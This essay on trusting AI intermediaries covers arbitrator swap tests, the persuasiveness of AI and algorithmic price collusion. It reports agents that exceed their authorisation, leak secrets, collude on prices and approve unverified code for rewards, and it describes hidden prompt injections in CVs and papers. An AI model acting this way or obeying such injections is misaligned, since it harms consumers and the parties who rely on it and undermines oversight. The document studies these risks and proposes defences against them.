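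A cap on single runs also doesn't cover much of what worries Amodei and the employees who signed the July letter. Automated AI research involves thousands of small experiments, none of them near 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Limiting that research would mean capping the total computing a company uses for it, which would require distinguishing research computing from computing that serves customers, every day and at every site.

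### Is verification good enough to start?

Supporters can point out that verification doesn't have to be perfect. If six methods each missed a violation half the time, and their failures were independent, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. Even a single slow method may be enough. If inspectors had a 15 per cent chance each month of discovering a secret training run that takes a year, they would probably find it within five months, and would have an 86 per cent chance of finding it before it ended.

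Sceptics can answer that the failures wouldn't be independent, because a government that controls a site can deceive the instruments, staff and visitors there all at once. A harder problem is that even if cheating is discovered, the only penalty may be that the other side resumes training. If the cheat already has a five-month lead, and both sides believe such a lead in self-improving AI could be decisive, that threat won't deter anyone.

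The political obstacles are at least as serious as the technical ones. Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting chip exports while it negotiates, which gives China a reason to see a cap as another way to hold it back. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. The states have also not yet said what they would want to limit.

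The sceptics are probably right to doubt that two hostile states would trust their security to a strict cap, but their case against preparing for limits is less convincing. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who also led the Institute for Progress report, aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs, but they warn in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that their version of it will be impossible without work now. A register of new chips would be a sensible first step, because every month without one adds to the number of chips that nobody can account for later. Meanwhile, American companies could let an AI auditor check an agreed limit at one data centre, and pay experts to try to hide a training run from it.

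## When can an AI intermediary be trusted?

An AI system could mediate between two farms that share an aquifer, audit their wells and judge their disputes. Before relying on it, each owner would want to know whether it is neutral between them, whether it is competent at the work, and whether the other side could manipulate it. They would also want to know whether it follows the instructions they both gave it, whether it is independent of the company that runs it, and whether anyone can correct its mistakes. A system can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, an arbitrator that decides by tossing a coin is neutral but not competent.

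### Swapping the parties

A swap test checks for neutrality by running the same case twice and changing only a detail that should not affect the outcome. The tester might exchange the parties' names, reverse the order of their arguments or translate the file. If an arbitrator fines one farm for overdrawing, it should also fine the other farm when their names are exchanged.

Suppose a tester gives an LLM arbitrator 100 old disputes between Farm A and Farm B, then gives it the same disputes with the names swapped. In 80, the verdict follows the facts, so the winner's name changes with the swap. In the other 20, the same farm wins both times. If A wins 15 of these and B wins 5, the arbitrator probably favours A, because chance would produce a split this uneven only about 4 per cent of the time. If each wins 10, the arbitrator's verdicts are inconsistent but show no sign of favouring either farm.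 The tester should also repeat some cases unchanged, since an LLM can give different verdicts on the same input.

The order of the arguments can change an AI's decision. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had LLMs decide 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, using arguments that other LLMs wrote. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 per cent of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58 per cent with GPT-5 nano, a small model run on its lowest reasoning setting.

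Part of this is ordinary instability. With no arguments to read, Gemini gave its usual answer 92 per cent of the time, so two runs could disagree up to 15 per cent of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). The order may therefore have had no effect on Gemini. Claude gave its usual answer 97 per cent of the time, which would explain disagreement in at most 6 per cent of trials. Unless reading arguments makes Claude much less stable, the order probably caused most of its changes.

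The order in which two answers are presented affects stronger models less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), reversing the order changed 32 per cent of a small model's verdicts and 12 to 15 per cent of those from the stronger MiniMax models. An AI arbitrator can guard against this by hearing each case in both orders and sending it to a person if the verdicts differ.

Names seem to matter most when the parties have a well-known quarrel. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven LLMs invented violations of international law and swapped which country was the aggressor. Another LLM scored the difference between the two answers from 0 (equal treatment) to 15. For every model, scores were 0.5 to 2.1 points higher for rival countries than for fictional countries or real ones without a recent conflict. Rewording the opening sentence also changed the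 answers, but swapping the names added 1.24 points beyond that for rivals, compared with 0.57 for the other countries.

Some of the unequal treatment was a refusal to engage. One Qwen model, from China, rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22 per cent of the pairs that involved rivals. An arbitrator that dismissed one side's complaint as implausible would have ruled against that side without hearing its case.

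To test whether language affects LLMs' judgments, Yin (2026, *Does the Judge Prefer English?*) had four LLMs pick the better of two answers in 419 pairs, then translated the pairs into Chinese or a mixture of Chinese and English. Between 10.7 and 14.4 per cent of the choices changed. The models usually called an answer and its translation a tie, so they did not prefer English, but all four were more accurate in English. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 79 per cent in English to 73 per cent in Chinese. Two parties who both write in Chinese might therefore get an arbitrator that is equally fair to both but wrong more often. The language in which the model reasons may matter even more. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) found that changing the reasoning language shifted moral verdicts about twice as much as changing the language of the question, so a bilingual contract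 should specify both the input language and the reasoning language.

Writing style is harder to swap, because people don't notice their own style. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) had LLMs decide remedies for real complaints from a US consumer-finance database. Complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or better-off people got slightly more generous remedies. Rewording a complaint also often changed the sum awarded, which probably matters more to any one person than the small average gap. Rewriting every complaint in a standard style reduced some gaps but reversed others, and it did not make individual decisions more stable.

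### Bias that a swap test misses

*CyberJurors* (2026), a simulation of verdicts in online-shopping disputes, found that LLMs were much less accurate when the seller should have won. A tester can't detect this problem by swapping the buyer and the seller, because that changes the facts of the case. The tester needs cases with an agreed right answer, and has to compare the arbitrator's accuracy when the buyer should win with its accuracy when the seller should win.

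Averages can also hide bias. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) gave LLM judges the same text under filenames that suggested different authors. In an early analysis, consistent preferences for certain labels made up 57 per cent of the label bias in OpenAI's Sol and 62 per cent in Google's Argon, but only 19 per cent in Anthropic's Sonnet. The rest of the bias varied from text to text. These figures come from only four texts and are unreliable, but they illustrate the problem. An arbitrator whose bias varies like this could favour each farm equally often over a hundred cases and still be unfair in many of them.

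Mediators for large groups have to be fair to minorities. The Habermas Machine gave the minority its proportional weight in groups of about five. But when *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had LLMs summarise 1,000 opinions at a time, every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. Such summaries also depend on the order in which the LLM reads the opinions, according to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026). Hale and Gratch, who tested mediators on Americans, warn that LLMs may take too Western a view of disputes between people from different cultures.

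### Judging the case or the advocate

Parties can test an AI arbitrator's competence on past disputes of the same kind. GPT-5 did very well on a case with a clear legal answer. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) found that models sometimes chose a different winner when asked exactly the same hard question again. Experts also disagree on such questions, so a tester has no agreed answers to check the verdicts against.

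Suttle and Lillis therefore measured how much the verdict depended on who argued the case. They assigned stronger and weaker LLM advocates to the two sides at random. If the judge ignored the quality of the advocacy, each advocate would win half the time. Instead, the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63 to 90 per cent of trials, depending on the judge. If the farms' delegates write their submissions, the farm with the better model may win cases it should lose.

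Some effect is desirable, because a good judge should respond when an advocate finds a legal point that the other side missed. But giving the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case hardly reduced the gap between them, which suggests that skilful presentation also mattered.

A judge can be hard to sway and still judge badly. The 63 per cent came from GPT-5 nano, the same model that changed its verdict in 58 per cent of trials when the order changed. It probably resisted the better advocate because it couldn't distinguish good arguments from bad ones. Parties should therefore look at both results together.

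### Tricks and pressure from one side

To test resistance to manipulation, the farms could pay experts to try to win cases they ought to lose. One method is to hide instructions to the AI in a document, where software reads them but people don't see them. *PhantomLint* (2025) found such text in real CVs, draft papers and theses. In nearly all of those CVs, the hidden text instructed the LLM to recommend the applicant. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) reviews studies that found that hidden instructions can change the scores and decisions LLMs give in academic peer review. One defence is to compare the text the software extracts with what a person sees on the page, and ask the party that filed the document to explain any difference.

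Less blatant tricks also work. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that fake references and elaborate formatting sway both LLM and human judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that even strong models were highly susceptible to several biases of this kind. An arbitrator could reduce the risk by checking every reference and setting a page limit.

Another risk is that a model will change its decision under direct pressure from one party. Suttle and Lillis had each model decide a case without arguments, then gave it an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed its decision in 11 to 18 per cent of trials when the prompt left out its earlier answer, and in 55 to 66 per cent when the prompt included it. GPT-5.1 reversed in no more than 11 per cent of trials when its earlier answer was included. With some models, a party would have a large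 advantage if it were the only one able to respond to a draft ruling. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator avoids this because the parties never see its draft.

Tessler and colleagues warn that a mediator that adds up how strongly people feel may reward those who exaggerate. Asking people to rank proposals limits this, because someone who ranks a proposal last can't push it any lower.

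### Influence over the parties

An AI mediator could talk someone into poor terms even if nobody has tampered with it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

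In the fourth, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to AI gave 21 pence more.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. People were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had made things up.

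The participants were discussing policy with strangers, and people may be harder to persuade when their own money is at stake. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But parties often sign at the end of a mediation, so someone who agreed to a bad settlement might change their mind later and still be bound by it. Short messages and a right to withdraw would give some protection, though the experiments don't show how much of the effect fades within a few days.

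### Who gives the instructions

An intermediary is loyal if it does what the parties jointly told it to do and nothing more. To test this, the farms could put a distinctive fact in one side's confidential briefing and check whether the mediator mentions it to the other side. They could also tell the mediator not to press anyone to accept, then see what it does when the talks stall. Hale and Gratch stress that a mediator must leave the decision to the parties.

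Current models don't reliably pass this kind of test. Some AI delegates revealed budgets they had been told to keep secret, and others overspent. In 2026 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, AI agents went well beyond what anyone had authorised them to do. Ordinary software should therefore enforce the most important limits.

Independence is harder to test, because the company that built or runs the system may have its own interests. Attestation can show that the agreed program is running, but the developer could still have trained it to favour someone. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone has equal access to the models, suppliers could tilt contests of persuasion by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

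*Poli-Bias* shows why a state might worry about using a rival's model. Two Chinese models, both from the Qwen family, were 1.6 and 2.4 points less even-handed in scenarios that involved China than in those with other rival countries. The difference was at most 0.55 points for the other five models, including one from another Chinese company, MiniMax. The cause could be the training data or rules about refusing sensitive topics. The scores don't show which country the models favoured.

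The farms could run a swap test in which one party is the operator or its biggest customer. They should also find out who pays for the system and who can change its instructions. If one farm's bank owns the operator, a good test result may not reassure the other farm.

### Appeals that correct more than they spoil

Suppose an arbitrator gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and every loser appeals. A reviewer corrects 80 of the 100 wrong rulings but also overturns 45 of the 900 right ones, which leaves 65 errors. If the reviewer runs on a similar model and misreads cases in the same way, it might correct only 20 wrong rulings while still overturning 45 right ones. That would leave 125 errors, more than the original 100.

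To test an appeal system, the farms could mix wrong rulings with right ones and count how many of each it overturns. No such figures seem to exist for the people who review AI-drafted awards. The reviewer should also check that the result follows from the reasons, because Suttle and Lillis noticed that a model's final answer occasionally seemed to contradict the reasoning before it.

### When every role runs on one model

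Suppose the farms' delegates, the mediator and the arbitrator all run on the same LLM, which takes "a dry year" to mean low rainfall from January to December. But both farmers mean a dry summer. Neither delegate objects to the wording, the mediator sees nothing to clarify, and two years later the arbitrator confirms a reading that neither farmer intended.

If each of the four systems independently missed 10 per cent of such flaws, all four would miss only one flaw in 10,000, but if they always missed the same flaws, all four would miss one in ten. A hidden instruction that worked on one system would probably work on the others too. The same weakness could also affect thousands of other contracts that relied on the model.

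An arbitrator may also favour a delegate that runs on the same model. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites evidence that LLM judges prefer text from their own family of models.

Several copies of the model can't solve this by voting. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that majority votes help LLM judges less than expected, because the judges' errors coincide. The study measures this with a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if judges err independently and 1 if they always err together. For nine judges that are each right 70 per cent of the time, the study's formula gives the majority an accuracy of 90 per cent if *ρ* is 0, 78 per cent if it is 0.2, and 72 per cent if it is 0.5.

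Models from different developers probably share fewer blind spots than models from the same developer, although they have learned from much of the same text. But using several developers' models means that more companies handle the parties' secrets, and two weak models can outvote a good one. Each side will also argue for the models it expects to favour it. *Who Does What?* (2026) reviews research finding that LLM agents tend to side with the majority, so the models should vote before they see each other's answers.

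For the farms, a second model is probably worth adding, but a large panel isn't. They could choose an arbitrator from a different developer than their mediator and delegates, and have another model check its rulings. If the two models disagreed, a person would decide. This would catch many errors that only one model makes, but none that both make.

### Whether people accept AI intermediaries

People may accept an unreliable system or reject a reliable one. Tessler and colleagues report that people saw the Habermas Machine's statements as more impartial than those of human mediators. They also warn of algorithm aversion, in which people distrust an algorithm even when it does better than a person. In Germany, people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it.

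How an AI system takes part also matters. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested AI in groups where junior members disagreed with senior ones. When the AI posted counterarguments of its own, the juniors became more satisfied. When it also reworded and posted the juniors' private messages, they wrote more but felt less safe, less influential and less satisfied. Seniors often discounted messages written by the AI, and juniors felt the reworded ones were no longer fully theirs. An AI mediator carrying messages between two farms could have the same problem if one owner dismisses everything it writes.

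Evidence on arbitrators is thinner. The AI Arbitrator's slow start says little about public trust, since parties may have refused it for tactical reasons.

Parties have to consent to an AI intermediary, so their acceptance matters, but it is poor evidence that the system deserves their trust. In Bergen and Kraus's studies, students' trust rose significantly only with the more flattering version of the program. Participants in Anthropic's market didn't seem to notice when they had a weaker delegate. A swap test or a deliberate attack can therefore reveal much that a satisfaction survey would miss.

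### What low and high stakes require

The evidence needed to trust an intermediary depends on how much damage an error would do and how much someone would spend to cause one. Participants at the Cooperative AI Foundation's retreat suggested trying new tools in places such as California, Taiwan and Estonia before using them for more serious decisions.

| Condition | A $2,000 dispute over a pump | A treaty between rival states |
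|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Swap tests on similar disputes | Swap tests by both states, in both languages |
| Competence | A known error rate, with unclear cases sent to a person | Experts check every important finding |
| Resistance to manipulation | Checks for hidden text and false references | Attacks by expert teams from both states |
| Loyalty | Software limits on payments and disclosure | The same limits, on machines with no outside connection |
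| Independence | An operator with no stake in either party | A model and hardware that neither state controls alone |
| Appeal | A person, for a fee the loser can afford | The states decide, and the AI only reports |

Current systems could probably meet the requirements for the pump dispute if the contract is clear and the evidence is simple. They would still need tests on that kind of case, because results from exam questions or international law may not carry over. For the treaty, resistance to manipulation and independence are the hardest conditions, because a state could spend years looking for a weakness and most leading models come from companies in the United States or China.

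Small disputes can also add up to high stakes. A landlord with 5,000 disputes of $400 each has $2 million at risk. It would be worth the landlord's while to find a trick that fools the arbitrator, but no tenant could afford to investigate it with only $400 at stake. An operator that handles many small cases should test its system as thoroughly as the total amount at stake requires, and look for patterns in who wins.

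## Who could be harmed by easier agreements?

An AI intermediary can be neutral, competent and loyal to both parties and still help them harm someone else. Joint gains include only an agreement's effects on the people who make it. Those gains may come from losses to outsiders, and a weaker party may sign only because refusing would be worse.

### How two drillers gain by fixing prices

Suppose a valley has two well-drilling firms, and each can drill a well for $10,000, including a normal return. At that price, farms order 100 wells a year, and each $1,000 increase reduces orders by ten. If the firms compete, the price falls to about $10,000. If they agree to charge $15,000, they sell 50 wells and share $250,000 in extra profit, all of it paid by their customers. Another 50 farms go without wells that were worth more to them than $10,000, which costs them a further $125,000. In total, the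 farms lose $375,000, which is $125,000 more than the firms gain.

The drillers have the same commitment problem as the two farms on the aquifer. Each firm earns $125,000 a year at the agreed price, but a firm that secretly cuts its price to $14,000 wins all 60 orders and earns $240,000. The other firm would notice that it had lost orders but might be unable to prove why.

Now suppose each firm puts $150,000 in escrow, which it loses if an auditor flags it for cheating. As with the pumping limit, the penalty works only if the monitoring is accurate enough. Suppose an AI auditor that reads both firms' invoices flags a cheating firm 90 per cent of the time and an honest firm 10 per cent of the time. Cheating then adds 0.8 × $150,000 = $120,000 to a firm's average penalty, which is more than the $115,000 it gains, so the cartel holds. If the firms rely on gossip instead, and a cheating firm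 is flagged only 50 per cent of the time and an honest firm still 10 per cent, cheating adds only $60,000 to the average penalty. That is less than the gain, so the cartel collapses.

Courts don't enforce price-fixing contracts, so cartels have to police themselves, and many break up when a member cheats. An escrow program could do this policing for them. Tewolde calls contracts and game-theoretic mediators "morality-agnostic" because they work even if no player cares about the others. His group is now studying whether these tools also help players collude against third parties.

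### Evidence that AI agents collude

LLMs can reach high prices without any such device. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two LLM agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents couldn't exchange messages, but each saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation.

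The researchers ran 21 trials of GPT-4 with each of two prompts, and both led to prices above the competitive level. With the prompt that stressed profit, the firms earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. The other prompt, which mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, led to lower prices. To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers reset the market to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and the agent then charged more. In an August 2026 version of the paper, they report that their main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

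Agents can also divide up a market. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes an experiment in which firms run by LLMs chose how much of several goods to produce. *Institutional AI* (2026), which builds on that experiment, describes a version with two firms and two goods, in which each firm could make one good more cheaply than its rival. In all ten reported runs, each firm took over almost the whole market for that good without communicating with the other. Competing firms would also specialise to some extent, but with the costs in this experiment, textbook competition would give the cheaper producer only about 64 per cent of each good's sales.

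Some agents propose collusion openly. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had suggested common prices to rival agents in a business simulation, and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

Letting sellers communicate doesn't always make a cartel profitable. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated metals market with five LLM sellers and five LLM buyers, where the competitive price was $90. Sellers who could message each other asked for higher prices, and their average sale price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 for sellers who couldn't. But their total profit was lower, probably because their high asking prices lost them sales. The margins of error overlap for both price and profit.

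High prices also don't prove that anyone is enforcing them. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, and watched how its rival responded. Of nine LLMs that set prices from a prompt alone, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Other models charged high prices because they followed crude rules that ignored the market. Training can produce enforcement by accident. When the researchers trained a small model against a rival that kept undercutting it, the model learned to match price cuts, and copies of it then held each other to high prices in four of nine training runs.

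LLM agents therefore seem better at settling into high prices than at keeping them there. A contract with penalties and an AI auditor would supply the enforcement they lack.

There is direct evidence that AI sellers charge more when they can watch each other. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two LLM sellers charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price when each could see the other's past prices, and 7 per cent more when only one could. Having more sellers eventually helped customers too, with prices 36 per cent above the competitive level with three sellers but 3 per cent above it with five.

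In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that how a firm sets up its LLM can matter as much as which model it uses. Agents that chose a price every round using a full record of the market, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high. Agents that worked from periodic summaries of their own results moved towards the competitive price.

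### Threats that bind

Commitment can also hurt one of the parties. Suppose again that the farmer with the irrigation pump would accept as little as $6,000 and her neighbour would pay up to $9,000. She gives the sale to a delegate that refuses anything below $8,900 and that even she can't override. If the neighbour believes this, he does best to pay, which leaves him $100 of the $3,000 in joint gains. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in the 1950s how a negotiator can gain by giving up the power to concede. But the neighbour can do the same by committing to pay no more than $6,100.

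| | Neighbour stays flexible | Neighbour commits to $6,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer stays flexible | Each gains $1,500 | Farmer $100, neighbour $2,900 |
| Farmer commits to $8,900 | Farmer $2,900, neighbour $100 | No sale, each gains $0 |

If one side commits first and the other sees it, the first side wins. If they choose at the same moment, then in the only equilibrium where both behave alike, each commits with a probability of 14/15. The sale then fails 87 per cent of the time, and each side gains $193 on average. With milder demands of $8,000 and $7,000, each side commits a third of the time and only one sale in nine fails.

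Each side therefore has a reason to commit first, even if it knows little about the other. Researchers call this a commitment race. Software could speed it up, because a program can bind itself within seconds and prove it by showing its code. A delegate that reads that code and responds sensibly will give in, so its owner may prefer one that doesn't read it. Haste also causes mistakes. If the neighbour's limit turns out to be $8,500, the farmer's delegate will refuse a sale that both the farmer and the neighbour want. The same mistake between two armed states could start a war.

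### Making a clash less costly

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a partial remedy, the safe Pareto improvement. The parties change the game their delegates play so that everyone does at least as well as they would have in the original game, however it turned out. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) explains that this can work even if nobody can predict which equilibrium the players would reach.

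Making a clash less harmful in the pump negotiation can leave both sides worse off. Suppose the neighbour rents the pump for a weekend after a clash, which gains each side $50. Each side then commits 97 per cent of the time instead of 93, because it has less to lose, and its average gain falls from $193 to $148. The change is safe only if the delegates bargain exactly as if a clash still left both sides with nothing, and arrange the rental afterwards. Each side's average gain then rises to about $237. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that similarly work out what their owners' usual strategies would produce and, if the result is wasteful, replace it with one that is better for both.

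It is hard to ensure that the delegates bargain as before. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) assumes that players treat two games with the same structure in the same way. An LLM that is told about the rental might not, and an owner who knows about it might tell the delegate to be tougher. The two sides also have to agree on the rent, which could start another race. A safe Pareto improvement doesn't undo a successful threat either. If only the farmer commits, she still gets $2,900 and the neighbour $100. Researchers are still working out where the idea applies, as in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026).

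### Terms that a weaker party can't refuse

Some people accept bad terms even though no one threatens them. Suppose every large landlord in a town uses a lease that sends disputes to an AI arbitrator of the landlord's choice. A tenant expects this to cost her about $60 a year, but looking for a different lease would cost her $2,000. She signs, and the landlord can say that she consented. In the United States, companies can often combine such arbitration clauses with a ban on class actions, so thousands of customers with the same small complaint must each bring a separate claim.

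Automatic enforcement also removes some of the leniency that people rely on. A landlord who would have to sue over rent that is two days late usually waits, but a program can take a late fee from the tenant's deposit immediately. The landlord may also have a better AI delegate than the tenant does.

Cheap arbitration could still help the same tenant if she were free to choose it. For example, the arbitration clause could bind only the landlord, so that the tenant could decide, once a dispute arises, whether to use the AI arbitrator or go to court. Landlords would have less reason to pick a biased arbitrator, since tenants could avoid it.

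### Can developers favour the good uses?

Forethought accepts that confidential coordination could help companies fix prices, criminals organise and small groups plot coups. It still argues for building coordination tools, if developers choose "defence-favoured" designs and take care to limit misuse. It expects very large benefits, including making it easier for the rest of society to organise against abuses. It also thinks someone will build these tools anyway, so careful developers can do more good by starting early and influencing which versions spread.

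Forethought hasn't settled which designs qualify, but it regards open tools for group discussion as low-risk, along with widely available tools for finding weaknesses in an institution's rules. Openness and wide access are reasonable tests, but they don't separate good uses from bad ones very well. Requiring openness would rule out a secret cartel, but also the confidential monitoring that might make an arms agreement possible. Wide access keeps one company from having the only copy of a tool, but it also makes the tool available to every pair of drillers.

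In both the drillers' price agreement and the pumping agreement, two businesses promise to hold back and to pay a penalty if they don't. But the pumping agreement leaves water for a third farm, while the drillers' agreement costs other people $375,000. Some agreements both help and harm outsiders. For example, fishing crews that agree on a quota protect the fish but also raise the price.

It is just as hard to separate harmful from legitimate secret political organising. Suppose a coup plotter needs 30 officers and has to approach them one at a time. If each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting him, there is a 79 per cent chance that at least one will. A confidential service that revealed names only after 30 people had pledged would remove much of that risk. It would also reduce the risk of being reported for 30 officers who wanted to refuse an illegal order together.

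Critics can argue that better coordination will do more harm than good. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to gain. Small groups might also adopt new tools first. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter warned that the same tools allow "highly efficient collusion", and that power will go to whoever controls the systems people use to reach agreements.

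Olson's argument can also support Forethought's side. Easier discussion would hardly help the two drillers, who can already meet and talk. It could greatly help the 100 farms, which lose $3,750 each on average and might form a buyers' group if organising were easy. The drillers lack a way to trust each other, which secret monitoring and automatic penalties would provide. A more useful distinction may be between tools that help large groups talk and bargain openly, which probably favour the public, and tools that enforce secret promises between a few parties, which carry most of the risk.

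Even a good distinction may be hard to apply. If these tools are as close to inevitable as Forethought thinks, a cartel can use software from a less careful developer. Developers and regulators can probably influence how people coordinate when someone sets the rules, as an online marketplace does, but they have much less influence over parties who choose their own software and talk in private.

### Disclosure, secrecy and a say for outsiders

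Governments could require companies to show regulators how their pricing agents work. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official who told lawyers that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Bichler and colleagues conclude that inspecting the model and its prompt isn't enough, because other choices about how a firm deploys the model also affect prices. A regulator that could copy the whole system could repeat Tran and Yu's test with forced price cuts. Otherwise, it would need a realistic replica of the market.

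Limits on secrecy and data-sharing could make cartels harder to run. According to Keppo and colleagues, the Justice Department's case against RealPage, which makes software for setting rents, targeted the sharing of information between competitors. But when they repeated their experiment with GPT-5-mini, hiding one seller's prices from the other lowered the mark-up only from 57 to 42 per cent. An instruction to avoid collusion lowered prices much further, to below the competitive level. However, firms have little reason to give that instruction, and regulators may struggle to check whether they did.

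Reading the agents' messages helps only if their owners don't push them to collude. When Agrawal and colleagues added an overseer that could punish sellers for collusive messages, the average sale price fell from $90.52 to $86.24. When a message from the "CEO" threatened to shut down agents with poor margins, the average price rose to about $96, with or without the overseer.

Regulators also have to decide what to do with agents that have already colluded. In Cahyono (2026), *Sticky Collusion*, pairs of agents checked each other's code and earned rewards for approving it without the evidence the rules required. After being told that the rewards had stopped, they still approved unverified work in 56 to 100 per cent of episodes, depending on the model. Replacing one agent didn't stop the other from approving unverified work. Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion, and so did making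 the rule possible to follow, which it hadn't been in the original set-up. The study was small and didn't involve prices, but it suggests that a fine may not be enough unless the company also resets its agents.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) draws other measures from the ways people already fight collusion. One long-standing measure is leniency for the first cartel member to confess. If the drillers faced a large fine, each would have to worry that the other might report the agreement first, and the escrow program's records would make the confession easy to prove.

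Outsiders could also get a formal right to object, known as standing. For an agreement that affects a whole valley, the parties might have to publish its main terms a month before it takes effect, and anyone likely to lose from it could ask a court or regulator to review it. The owner of a third farm on the aquifer could point out that a proposed limit would move the pumping closer to that farm's well. The delay would burden honest parties, and a competitor might object just to obstruct a useful deal. The drillers would not publish their agreement, so their customers would also need the right to claim damages after someone exposed it.
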